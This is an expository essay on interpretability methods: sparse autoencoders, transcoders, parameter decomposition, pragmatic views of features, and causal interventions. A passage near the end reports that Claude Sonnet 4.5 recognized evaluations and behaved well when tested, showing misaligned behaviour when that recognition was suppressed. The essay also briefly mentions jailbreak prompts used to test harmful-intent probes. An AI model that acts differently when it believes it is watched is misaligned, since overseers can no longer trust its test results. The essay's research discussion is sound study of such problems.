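In this example, we can find the right direction from the next layer's weights. That is much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, because the functions share neurons and their regions of activation space overlap. A dictionary could return many directions in these regions that the next layer does not read separately. These directions might still look meaningful, because they would be active on the right kind of text.

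### A network that draws animals

Suppose a network can draw any animal we name. Its first thirty layers convert the text into about fifty variables that describe the animal, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these variables into shapes. If we train an SAE on activations from the second half while the network draws thousands of animals, it will probably return entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". These entries would be sparse and easy to describe.

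But no part of the second half of the network handles giraffes specifically. If we set the fifty variables to values that suit a unicorn, the network will draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns and the SAE has no entry for them. We therefore need the fifty variables to understand how the network draws. Looking for sparse features is a poor way to find them, because nearly every animal has some size, fur and tail, so the variables are rarely zero. Similarly, every gas has a temperature and a volume, and these are good variables for describing it because they can take almost any combination of values.

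One reply is that a language model performs many tasks but only a few at a time. An animal's height is irrelevant while the model continues a Latin sentence, so a variable for height would be inactive on most texts, and therefore sparse after all. A dictionary also has a limited number of entries. It could not hold a thousand combined entries for every task, so it might hold the fifty variables for drawing instead. This defence is reasonable for dictionaries of moderate size but weaker for very large ones, which have room for the combinations. Leask and colleagues found that entries in a large dictionary often combine several simpler things.

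### Why passing a causal test is not enough

The "giraffe" entry would pass a causal test. Steering along its direction would change size, fur and tail together, making the network's drawing more like a giraffe. This would show that the direction affects the output, but not that the network has a variable for giraffes.

A direction that is only close to the right one also passes a steering test. If the output depends only on one direction, a step along a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to it has 90 percent of the effect. An experimenter who does not know how large the effect should be cannot notice the missing 10 percent. In the squaring example, the main direction from principal component analysis has a cosine of 0.81 with (1, 2, 2), so steering along it would work fairly well.

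Causal tests can show that the network ignores a feature, but they are much less useful for choosing among several directions that all have some effect. Training a dictionary to preserve the output, as end-to-end SAEs do, uses more information about the later layers but still doesn't fully determine the directions. People who hold the computational view want a method that uses the structure of the computation to find the features in the first place.

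### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder describes a computation instead of a single set of activations. It usually stands in for an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Like an SAE, it computes sparse coefficients z from the MLP's input x, but it uses them to predict the MLP's output:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Dz

Each entry thus links a pattern in the input to a direction in the output.

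A crosscoder describes several layers with one list of coefficients. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds. An acausal crosscoder computes the coefficients from the activations a₁ to a_L of all the layers together, and then rebuilds each layer's activation from them:

z = σ(W₁a₁ + … + W_L a_L + c)

aₗ ≈ Dₗz

Here σ keeps only the largest coefficients, and each layer has its own matrices W and D. A causal crosscoder predicts later layers from earlier ones, so it generalizes the transcoder.

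Critics think these methods share part of the problem. Suppose activations lie on a curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A transcoder can divide the curve into segments and map each segment to its rotated copy. It will predict the layer's output very well, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every point and doesn't divide the curve. Training a transcoder also doesn't favour separate entries for colour and shape if combined entries are sparser.

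Another difficulty is that a transcoder usually has many more units than the MLP it replaces, so it can produce the right output in a different way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the final output. When the transcoders received the original model's activations in both training and testing, the prediction loss rose by as little as 0.18. When they were instead tested on activations that contained the errors of transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors present did badly without them, apparently because they had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each MLP does. Transcoders trained on one MLP at a time were less fragile, but inserting all four still raised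 the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

A list of features also leaves out how the features combine. A neuron that computes ReLU(f + g − 1) outputs 1 when f and g are both 1, but 0 when only one of them is 1 and the other is 0, so describing each feature separately cannot explain its output. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how common such mixing is in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. On average, the feature that contributed most to a neuron supplied only 30 percent of the features' total contribution. Keeping only that feature at each neuron of a middle layer retained 10 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. A training penalty on the smaller contributions raised this to 63 percent. A crosscoder can therefore learn features that interact less, but ordinary training does not ensure it.

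### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights into parts, instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the approach, sets three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

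*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how that first method worked. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate the importance of every part, ran the network with only the sum of the k most important parts, and trained those parts to reproduce the original output. The later method keeps the three requirements but replaces the gradient estimates with learned estimates of which parts the network can do without. It checks these estimates by weakening parts at random.

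The newer methods divide each weight matrix W into parts of the simplest kind, called rank-one matrices. Each part has a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how far an activation x points along v, and adds that multiple of u to the output:

Wx ≈ u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + …

If x is at right angles to v₁, the first part contributes nothing and we can remove it for that input. We can write a matrix as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the training objective has to determine which one we use.

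Bushnaq's group call their version VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. A second neural network estimates the importance g of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay. If the importance is 0, removing the part, completely or partly, should make no difference to the output. During training, the researchers multiply each part by a number between g and 1, called a mask, and minimize a weighted sum of five losses:

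- Random reconstruction: how much the output changes, measured by KL divergence, when the masks are random.
- Adversarial reconstruction: the same change when an optimizer looks for the masks that do the most damage.
- Importance: the sum of |g|ᵖ over all parts, which favours using few of them on each token. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training.
- Frequency: an extra charge for parts that are important often, which discourages merging two unrelated jobs into one part.
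- Remainder: the squared difference between the original matrix and the sum of its parts.

The masks guard against a trivial decomposition that has a separate part for every training text, built to reproduce the output on that text and switched off on all the others. Such a decomposition would need only one part at a time and fit the training data perfectly, but it would not explain how the network works. Random or adversarial masks partly switch on many of the supposedly idle parts, which would ruin the output. The masks also ensure that two parts that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one of them changes the output.

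### From toy networks to language models

In toy networks, where researchers know the mechanisms in advance, parameter decomposition can recover them. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use a one-layer network with 100 input features. A full decomposition finds 100 parts in the network's input matrix, one for each feature. Their method looks only for the parts that matter on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the weights in one undivided remainder. With three features as the target, it found exactly the three correct parts, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

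VPD's main test was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in those layers. The decomposition had 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many had recognizable roles. For example, in the attention matrices, which control how information moves between positions, one part responded to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be". The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts switched on.

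| Parts switched on | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the important parts do not account for everything it learned. The supposedly unimportant parts can also greatly change the model's output in some combinations. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because an optimizer can exploit tiny interference from circuits that are otherwise idle, but they expect that much more resistance is achievable.

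VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. With eight times as much capacity, it used roughly the same number of parts, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra entries. Comparing directions gives weaker evidence. In a transcoder with about 4,000 entries, 57 percent of the entries had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7 percent of the parts in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's parts rarely had even one close match between runs, so multiple matches were bound to be rare.

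This lack of agreement between seeds counts against the view that the weights determine one set of features. The average cosine similarity between a VPD part and its nearest match from another seed was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.44. Bushnaq's group suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to its computation. If so, reading features from the weights would rule out some sets of features but leave many equally good ones.

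### Larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the targeted method to a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. They targeted two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 248 parts that mattered for these lines. When they exchanged the write directions of selected parts, the model completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on other text barely changed. Training had not optimized for this exchange, so its success is good evidence that the parts carry the two associations. A decomposition trained on the two lines alone also reproduced the right completions, but removing its parts disrupted unrelated text. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorized phrases are an easy case.

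In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone do not determine the decomposition, and they use activations to constrain it. They train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and pair each entry with one part of a weight matrix, which is active exactly when the entry is. The parts must also reproduce the matrix's own output, so training does not depend on signals from the end of a deep network. The researchers decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in larger models up to Qwen3-8B.

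They compared their parts with VPD's on single matrices by giving a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Model | Parts tied to activations | VPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 22% |

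They also tried to alter single features of a separately trained SAE by deleting parts of the weights. On Qwen3-8B, their edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random deletions, while VPD's were slightly worse than random. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for larger models. These results count against that claim.

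Both tests favour parts that resemble activation features, though, because one measures how readable the parts are and the other measures their effects on an SAE. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that the output hold up when arbitrary parts are removed, because adding them had mixed or harmful effects. In their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. The version applied to the largest models therefore lacks much of what was meant to distinguish features of the model from features of the activations.

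Parameter decomposition also depends on sparsity. A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, but the most important circuits may be useful on many. In the drawing network, for example, if nearly every picture depends on all fifty variables, the importance loss does little to separate furriness from size, because any fifty parts that span the same space would be needed just as often.

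### The value of a readable description

Some critics reply that a description can be useful even if the network divides things up differently. Knowing that a model represents red squares tells us a good deal about what information it has, regardless of whether it uses one variable or two. If the later layers use only colour, the entries for "red square" and "red circle" will have the same effect on them, so we can work out the role of red from those effects. These critics also think researchers can largely fix the problem of unused patterns by using downstream effects, either to discard the entries that do nothing or to train the dictionary, while keeping most of what makes it readable.

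Defenders of the computational view answer that the same could be said of raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no error, and we could in principle work out every model feature from them by studying the later layers. The whole task of a decomposition is to find the right combinations of neurons, so anyone who needs the later layers to do it has accepted that the activations are not enough. The critics' best response is that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values. This helps us find out which concepts a model represents, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do with a new combination of them, such as the unicorn, which no list of known animals would include.

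## The view that the right partition depends on the purpose

On the pragmatic view, a partition or dictionary of activations is good only insofar as it helps someone do a particular job, such as detecting harmful requests or finding errors in a dataset. People with different jobs may need different ones. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from the disagreement between seeds. They treat an SAE's features as a useful decomposition, not a complete list of what the model uses.

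### Clusterings judged by their use

Researchers who study clustering had this argument first. In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that clustering should always be studied together with its end use, and that a single best method for every field is impossible. Supervised classification uses labelled training examples and a loss function that sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. Clustering has no labels, and people use clusters for too many purposes for one loss function to cover.

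A 2009 draft by Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson compares two uses of clustering. In the first, an online shop sorts a million products into a thousand clusters to shrink its database before building a recommendation system. The shop can try several clusterings and keep whichever leads to the best recommendations. It doesn't matter whether the clusters mean anything, or whether they would come out the same next time. In the second, a medical researcher is looking for unknown subtypes of a disease. She needs to know whether another sample of patients would give similar groups, because clusters that reflect only noise would lead her to spend her limited time on subtypes that don't exist.

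How much the disagreement between SAE runs matters therefore depends on the purpose. Two dictionaries that share 42 percent of their entries may be equally good for compressing activations, but the disagreement matters to someone who wants to publish one of the entries as a discovery.

Guyon and colleagues also reject two popular ways of comparing clustering methods. One treats existing labels as the correct groups, although the data may support several good clusterings, as the coloured shapes do. The other uses a general quality score, but for every score that favours one method, we can invent another that favours its rival. They mention a long dispute in biology over whether to classify organisms by observable traits or by ancestry. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a sparrow but is more closely related to the sparrow. No score can settle this dispute, because the two sides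 are answering different questions.

### Do clustering algorithms find natural kinds?

Some groups might exist regardless of anyone's purposes. Philosophers call these natural kinds and expect them to support predictions. Gold is a standard example, because we can predict the melting point of one piece of pure gold from that of another.

In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". As Mollema explains, Watson allows that a dataset can have more than one correct clustering. An algorithm might separate cats from dogs when we ask for two groups and separate breeds when we ask for more, and for Watson each result correctly answers a different question.

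Tom Sterkenburg was objecting to this claim when he argued that the substantive step is choosing a distance. He also objected that clustering has no clear criterion of success. Kleinberg's theorem suggests that every clustering method has some undesirable property, so even with a sensible distance we have no general reason to expect clustering to find natural kinds.

Watson replied that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. He argued that supervised methods also need someone to choose what they should minimize, and that little remains of any algorithm if we count all such choices as external. He also said that successful clusters should be stable when we resample the data and should generalize to new cases. He added that he had always meant that clustering is an essential part of any attempt to identify natural kinds.

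Mollema thinks both went too far. Scientists can use an imperfect algorithm to approximate a natural kind and then test the result, so the lack of an ideal algorithm does not show that clustering is useless for this. But "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental process resembling clustering would make Watson's claim true. His restated claim also does not help us choose between two dictionaries. Stability is a weak test when every run can make the same mistake.

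Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, suspects that no general theory of natural kinds will succeed. He recommends studying each kind together with the human aims behind it, which can be ethical or political as well as scientific. "Harmful request" is a category that depends on such aims, because people decide what it covers, whether or not a model represents it.

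### Groups that matter to a decision

Watson had earlier worked with David Kinney on a mathematical version of the pragmatic view. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, they criticize the method of Chalupka and colleagues, which groups causes that have the same effects. The method also groups two outcomes if every intervention makes them equally likely. Kinney and Watson argue that it keeps apart causes that a person could safely merge, and merges outcomes that a person has good reason to separate.

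Their example is someone deciding whether to smoke. The table shows invented probabilities of dying at each age. The brackets show the value this person places on each combination of choice and age.

| Choice | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marlboro | 2.6% (−950) | 25% (1,100) | 69.8% (2,100) | 2.6% (2,150) | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 2.4% (−990) | 25% (1,050) | 70.2% (2,050) | 2.4% (2,145) | 1,729 |
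| No smoking | 0.1% (−1,000) | 5% (1,000) | 94.8% (2,000) | 0.1% (2,050) | 1,947 |

Causal feature learning puts the two brands in separate groups because their effects differ by a fraction of a percentage point. It also groups dying before 50 with living past 90, because these outcomes are equally likely whichever choice the person makes.

Kinney and Watson group by usefulness instead. The expected utility of a choice c is

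EU(c) = Σ u(c, e) P(e | do(c))

where the sum runs over all outcomes e, and u(c, e) is the value of making choice c and getting outcome e. Two choices belong together if both have the highest expected utility, or if neither does. Two outcomes belong together if they are equally valuable whatever the choice. The two brands now form one group, since both fall short of 1,947, and early and late death are separate.

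The rule for choices is crude because it produces at most two groups, the best and the rest. It would put swallowing poison in the same group as smoking either brand of cigarettes, since none of these is the best option. If the person had to smoke, the two brands would be in different groups, because Marlboro would then be best. The grouping therefore suits only one decision with one set of options, and a person facing a slightly different decision has to group the options again.

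Different purposes can also divide the same network differently. The later layer's output was 3 for the red square, 1 for the red circle, −1 for the blue square and −3 for the blue circle, so each object had its own causal class. Two groups, split by colour, are enough for someone who only wants a positive output. Someone who wants an output as far from zero as possible would instead group the red square with the blue circle, which is the diagonal split.

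Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature data from the Pacific, in which Chalupka and colleagues had found four wind patterns with different effects. When Kinney and Watson added a strong preference for water close to 26°C, only one pattern stood out from the rest, an extreme form of the westerly wind that brings El Niño.

One might object that this method only repeats what the user wanted and discovers nothing about the Pacific. Kinney and Watson reply that all discovery serves goals. The smoking example gives a better answer, because it shows that the groups of choices depend on facts about smoking as well as on preferences. At every age of death, this person would rather have smoked Marlboro than not have smoked. If smoking did not shorten life, Marlboro would have the highest expected utility, and not smoking would join the other brand among the inferior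 choices, even though the person's preferences had not changed. The objection is largely right about the groups of outcomes, because the rule for forming them uses only the person's values.

### Doubts about a complete list of features

In interpretability, pragmatists mainly reject what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network computes entirely with directions that each stand for one understandable concept, so that a long enough list of features would fully describe the model. The weaker hypothesis that networks represent many concepts as directions is much less controversial.

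Critics doubt that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't obviously simpler than "greyhound". A network may also use variables that correspond to nothing in the text, such as a count of how often an internal step has run. Such a count would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure around it.

The most serious doubt is that a system can behave as if it had a concept without having any part that represents it. A chess program may prefer one move after searching through thousands of continuations, and no single variable has to contain the reason. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, although nothing inside them represents reproduction as a goal. If a language model could deceive people without having a feature for deception, a complete list of its features would not reveal the danger.

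How much of the hypothesis has to be true depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to certify a model as safe by checking every feature needs the strong version, while someone looking for one example of worrying behaviour only needs the model to represent that behaviour explicitly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in March 2025 that they did not know whether "true concepts" exist in a model, but that an approximate account could be good enough for many uses.

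### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should already help with some useful task. For the task, they chose detecting prompts in which a user wants to do harm, using activations from a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples that learns one weight for each number in the activation. The researchers compared it with probes that could use only one or a few SAE entries.

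They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested how well each probe worked on unfamiliar cases, using 3,850 prompts from different sources and with different jailbreaks. The researchers expected the SAE probes to do well on this second set, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

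Instead, the linear probe generalized better to unfamiliar prompts. It scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where 1 means that a probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single SAE entry could separate even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

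The dictionaries lacked some of the necessary information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of this loss.

The result doesn't show that the SAE found the wrong features of the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it, and that the probe may be combining many concepts. What counts as harmful intent also depends partly on the values of the people who labelled the prompts. Someone who believes that models have true features can therefore accept the result and keep most of that view. The result matters more to a pragmatist, because the dictionary failed at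 a task that people want done.

SAEs did help the researchers notice a flaw in their dataset, though they had not planned to study this. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by checking punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences, which probably improved the linear probe too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs can find such accidental patterns about as well.

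### From complete understanding to measurable tasks

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. At the end of 2025 it announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks and now wanted to validate each project on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a larger goal in AI safety. It judged that its 2024 work on SAEs had gone too slowly because it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, and nobody could say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error allowed people to do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes the same complaint about the whole field.

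The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or steering it. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of tests. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue that simple steering can be more effective than complex methods.

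Even a tool judged only by its use can depend on a causal claim. For this purpose, the direction had to reduce the model's recognition of tests without causing bad behaviour in some other way, though it did not have to be one of the model's own variables. If subtracting any direction of the same length had also produced misaligned behaviour in 8 percent of cases, the figure would have reflected damage to the model, and the pragmatic result would have been wrong.

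Some critics think the new approach will miss important discoveries. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh warns that a tool that puts a model's internal states into words can describe thoughts the model did not have. He or she thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result.

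*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows open-ended exploration but recommends setting a time limit on it and then using a proxy task to check the findings. This is a sensible way for one team to divide its time, but a time limit favours ideas that produce results quickly.

### What can make an explanation wrong

Even if the purpose decides which partition is right, an explanation that someone likes can still be wrong, because choosing a purpose does not determine whether a partition serves it. For example, a doctor who wants to predict survival can group tumours in many ways, but a grouping fails if patients in the different groups live equally long.

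The harder problem is that people often measure success on a substitute for what they want. A probe that looked for question marks would have succeeded on the researchers' first dataset and failed on real users' prompts. That probe would have failed at its true purpose of detecting harmful intent anywhere, but nobody can test a probe on every future prompt. We therefore need some reason to expect a probe to keep working, and knowing why it works is one of the best reasons.

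Some purposes therefore require much of what defenders of the computational view want. To predict what a network will draw when someone asks for a unicorn, we need the variables it uses for size and fur. To reduce "labrador" without also changing "dog", we need a direction that does not mix the two. A pragmatist will call these features good because they are useful, while a realist will explain their usefulness by saying that the network really has them. Both would choose the same features, at least if the network has features of this kind. DeepMind's results are a reason not to assume that today's sparse dictionaries have found them, since the sparse probes did worst where understanding should have helped most.

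For less demanding purposes, the pragmatic view may not give a unique answer either. Countless clusterings would give the online shop equally good recommendations, and a pragmatist has no reason to call any one of them the correct one. This is a problem only for someone who wanted the purpose to single out one partition.

### Looking for something nobody has thought of

The pragmatic view is easiest to apply when people already know what they want to find, because they can collect labelled examples, train a linear probe and measure its errors. They cannot do this for a concept that has not occurred to them. Calculating expected utility does not help either, because they cannot assign a value to an outcome they have not imagined.

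Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and two colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are most useful for proposing concepts that researchers did not know to look for, which people can then test by other means. Most of the negative results come from tasks in which researchers want to detect or steer a concept they can already name. The entry for question marks fits this argument, since nobody had asked for it and it was easy to check once found. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg later published the theory of atomic features, so recommending SAEs for a particular purpose is compatible with thinking that true features exist.

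A dictionary used for discovery can contain many bad entries and still be valuable if people test every proposal. Omissions are a greater worry, such as the Supreme Court entry that one of Paulo and Belrose's two runs missed. Training several dictionaries reduces this risk, and disagreement between runs is partly an advantage here because each run can produce something new. But people then have more entries to read, most of which won't be useful.

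Guyon and colleagues suggest testing whether clustering helps people explore data. People would use a clustering to form hypotheses, which researchers would then test on new data. The researchers would compare the results with those from a placebo, a clustering that contains no real information. For language models, the placebo could be a dictionary trained on a random network, since Heap and colleagues found that its entries can be almost as easy to describe as those from a trained network. To estimate how much a dictionary misses, researchers could train a model to have an unusual behavior and measure how often people using the dictionary find it without being told about it.

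## Whether intervention singles out one set of features

People who disagree about which features are right often still accept interventions as the final test. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that even researchers who find features by sparsity or variance often rely on interventions to judge whether those features matter. An intervention can show that a proposed feature has no effect, but it can single out one candidate only if all the others fail, and often several pass.

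### Swapping one variable

To test a complete explanation, researchers write it as a small algorithm and specify where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. They then change one variable in both the algorithm and the network and compare the answers. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a task about four shapes. The correct answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is False. An obvious algorithm is:

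- Y₁ is True if the first two shapes match.
- Y₂ is True if the last two shapes match.
- The answer is True if Y₁ and Y₂ are the same.

Suppose the input, called the base, is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Then Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False and the output is False. A second input, called the source, is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Here Y₁ is False, Y₂ is True and the output is again False. If we give Y₁ its source value and let Y₂ keep its base value, both are False, so the algorithm outputs True. For the matching interchange intervention, we run the network on the source, save the part of its activation that supposedly stores Y₁, insert it into the run on the base, and check whether the network also outputs True. Neither original run gave that output, so a successful swap cannot have just copied an output from one run to the other.

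Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network with hand-picked weights that matches the algorithm on all of them. In trained networks a variable rarely has its own neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation, swaps the values along some of the new axes, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

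Even when one explanation gets a perfect score, others remain possible. Some are only less detailed, such as an algorithm that computes Y₁ and does everything else in one step. Others use different features. For example, the four coloured objects from earlier have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If a later layer adds the two numbers, it could be reading colour along (1, 0) and shape along (0, 1) and adding them. Alternatively, the activation could store a single total along (1, 1), which the layer passes on, while the difference between the numbers, along (1, −1), has no effect.

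Both explanations score 100 percent. If we swap the red square's colour into the blue circle, we get (1, −1) and an output of 0, as the first explanation predicts. If we swap the red square's total into the blue square, we get (0, 2) and an output of 2, as the second predicts. We can choose any pair of axes and write an algorithm in terms of them that correctly predicts the result of every swap, just as we could describe the birds with "matched" instead of "white". The algorithm may be clumsy, but the score does not measure clumsiness.

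### Networks small enough to search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass their tests in very small networks. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first tested every subset of the neurons and connections to find circuits, meaning subsets that can do the task with everything else removed. They found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations of its neurons. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then started from an algorithm and looked for sets of neurons that could store its variables. They tested two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates and found 159 placements with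 a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm. So the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and its location were all ambiguous.

The 159 placements are the most relevant to causal tests because only they had to pass interchange interventions. The 45,543 interpretations had to meet the weaker requirement of fitting the activations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it is not surprising that many small circuits get all of them right.

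The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. However, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also far larger. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

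*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two possible reasons for such ties. Only one explanation may be true but the evidence too limited to identify it, or the network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own. The paper argues that redundant mechanisms are the main problem for causal methods, and recommends more varied and targeted interventions. These could show that a network has two mechanisms, but would not single out one as the real one.

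### Activating a pathway the network does not use

An intervention can also succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number passes x to the output. The first also varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

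To patch along a direction v of length one, we replace the base activation's component along v with the source's:

patched = base + (source·v − base·v) v

Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two numbers, changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third number is still 1. The patch added half of the difference between the inputs' first numbers to the second number, which is 0 without the patch. Patching either of the first two numbers alone would not have changed the output.

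Makelov and his co-authors looked for the same effect in GPT-2. A typical prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the signal inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

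The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means that the log odds favor the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
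| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction, without the part the output ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, had no effect of the expected sign. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. Many directions are mapped to zero, because the activation has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output only 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions with no effect on the output. The residual stream direction passed both checks, so DAS can also find directions that the model uses.

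### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good feature can easily lie partly in such a direction. They apply the check to the third number in the copying network, which supposedly carries the signal. The output weights ignore part of that direction too, and they calculate that patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the genuine direction.

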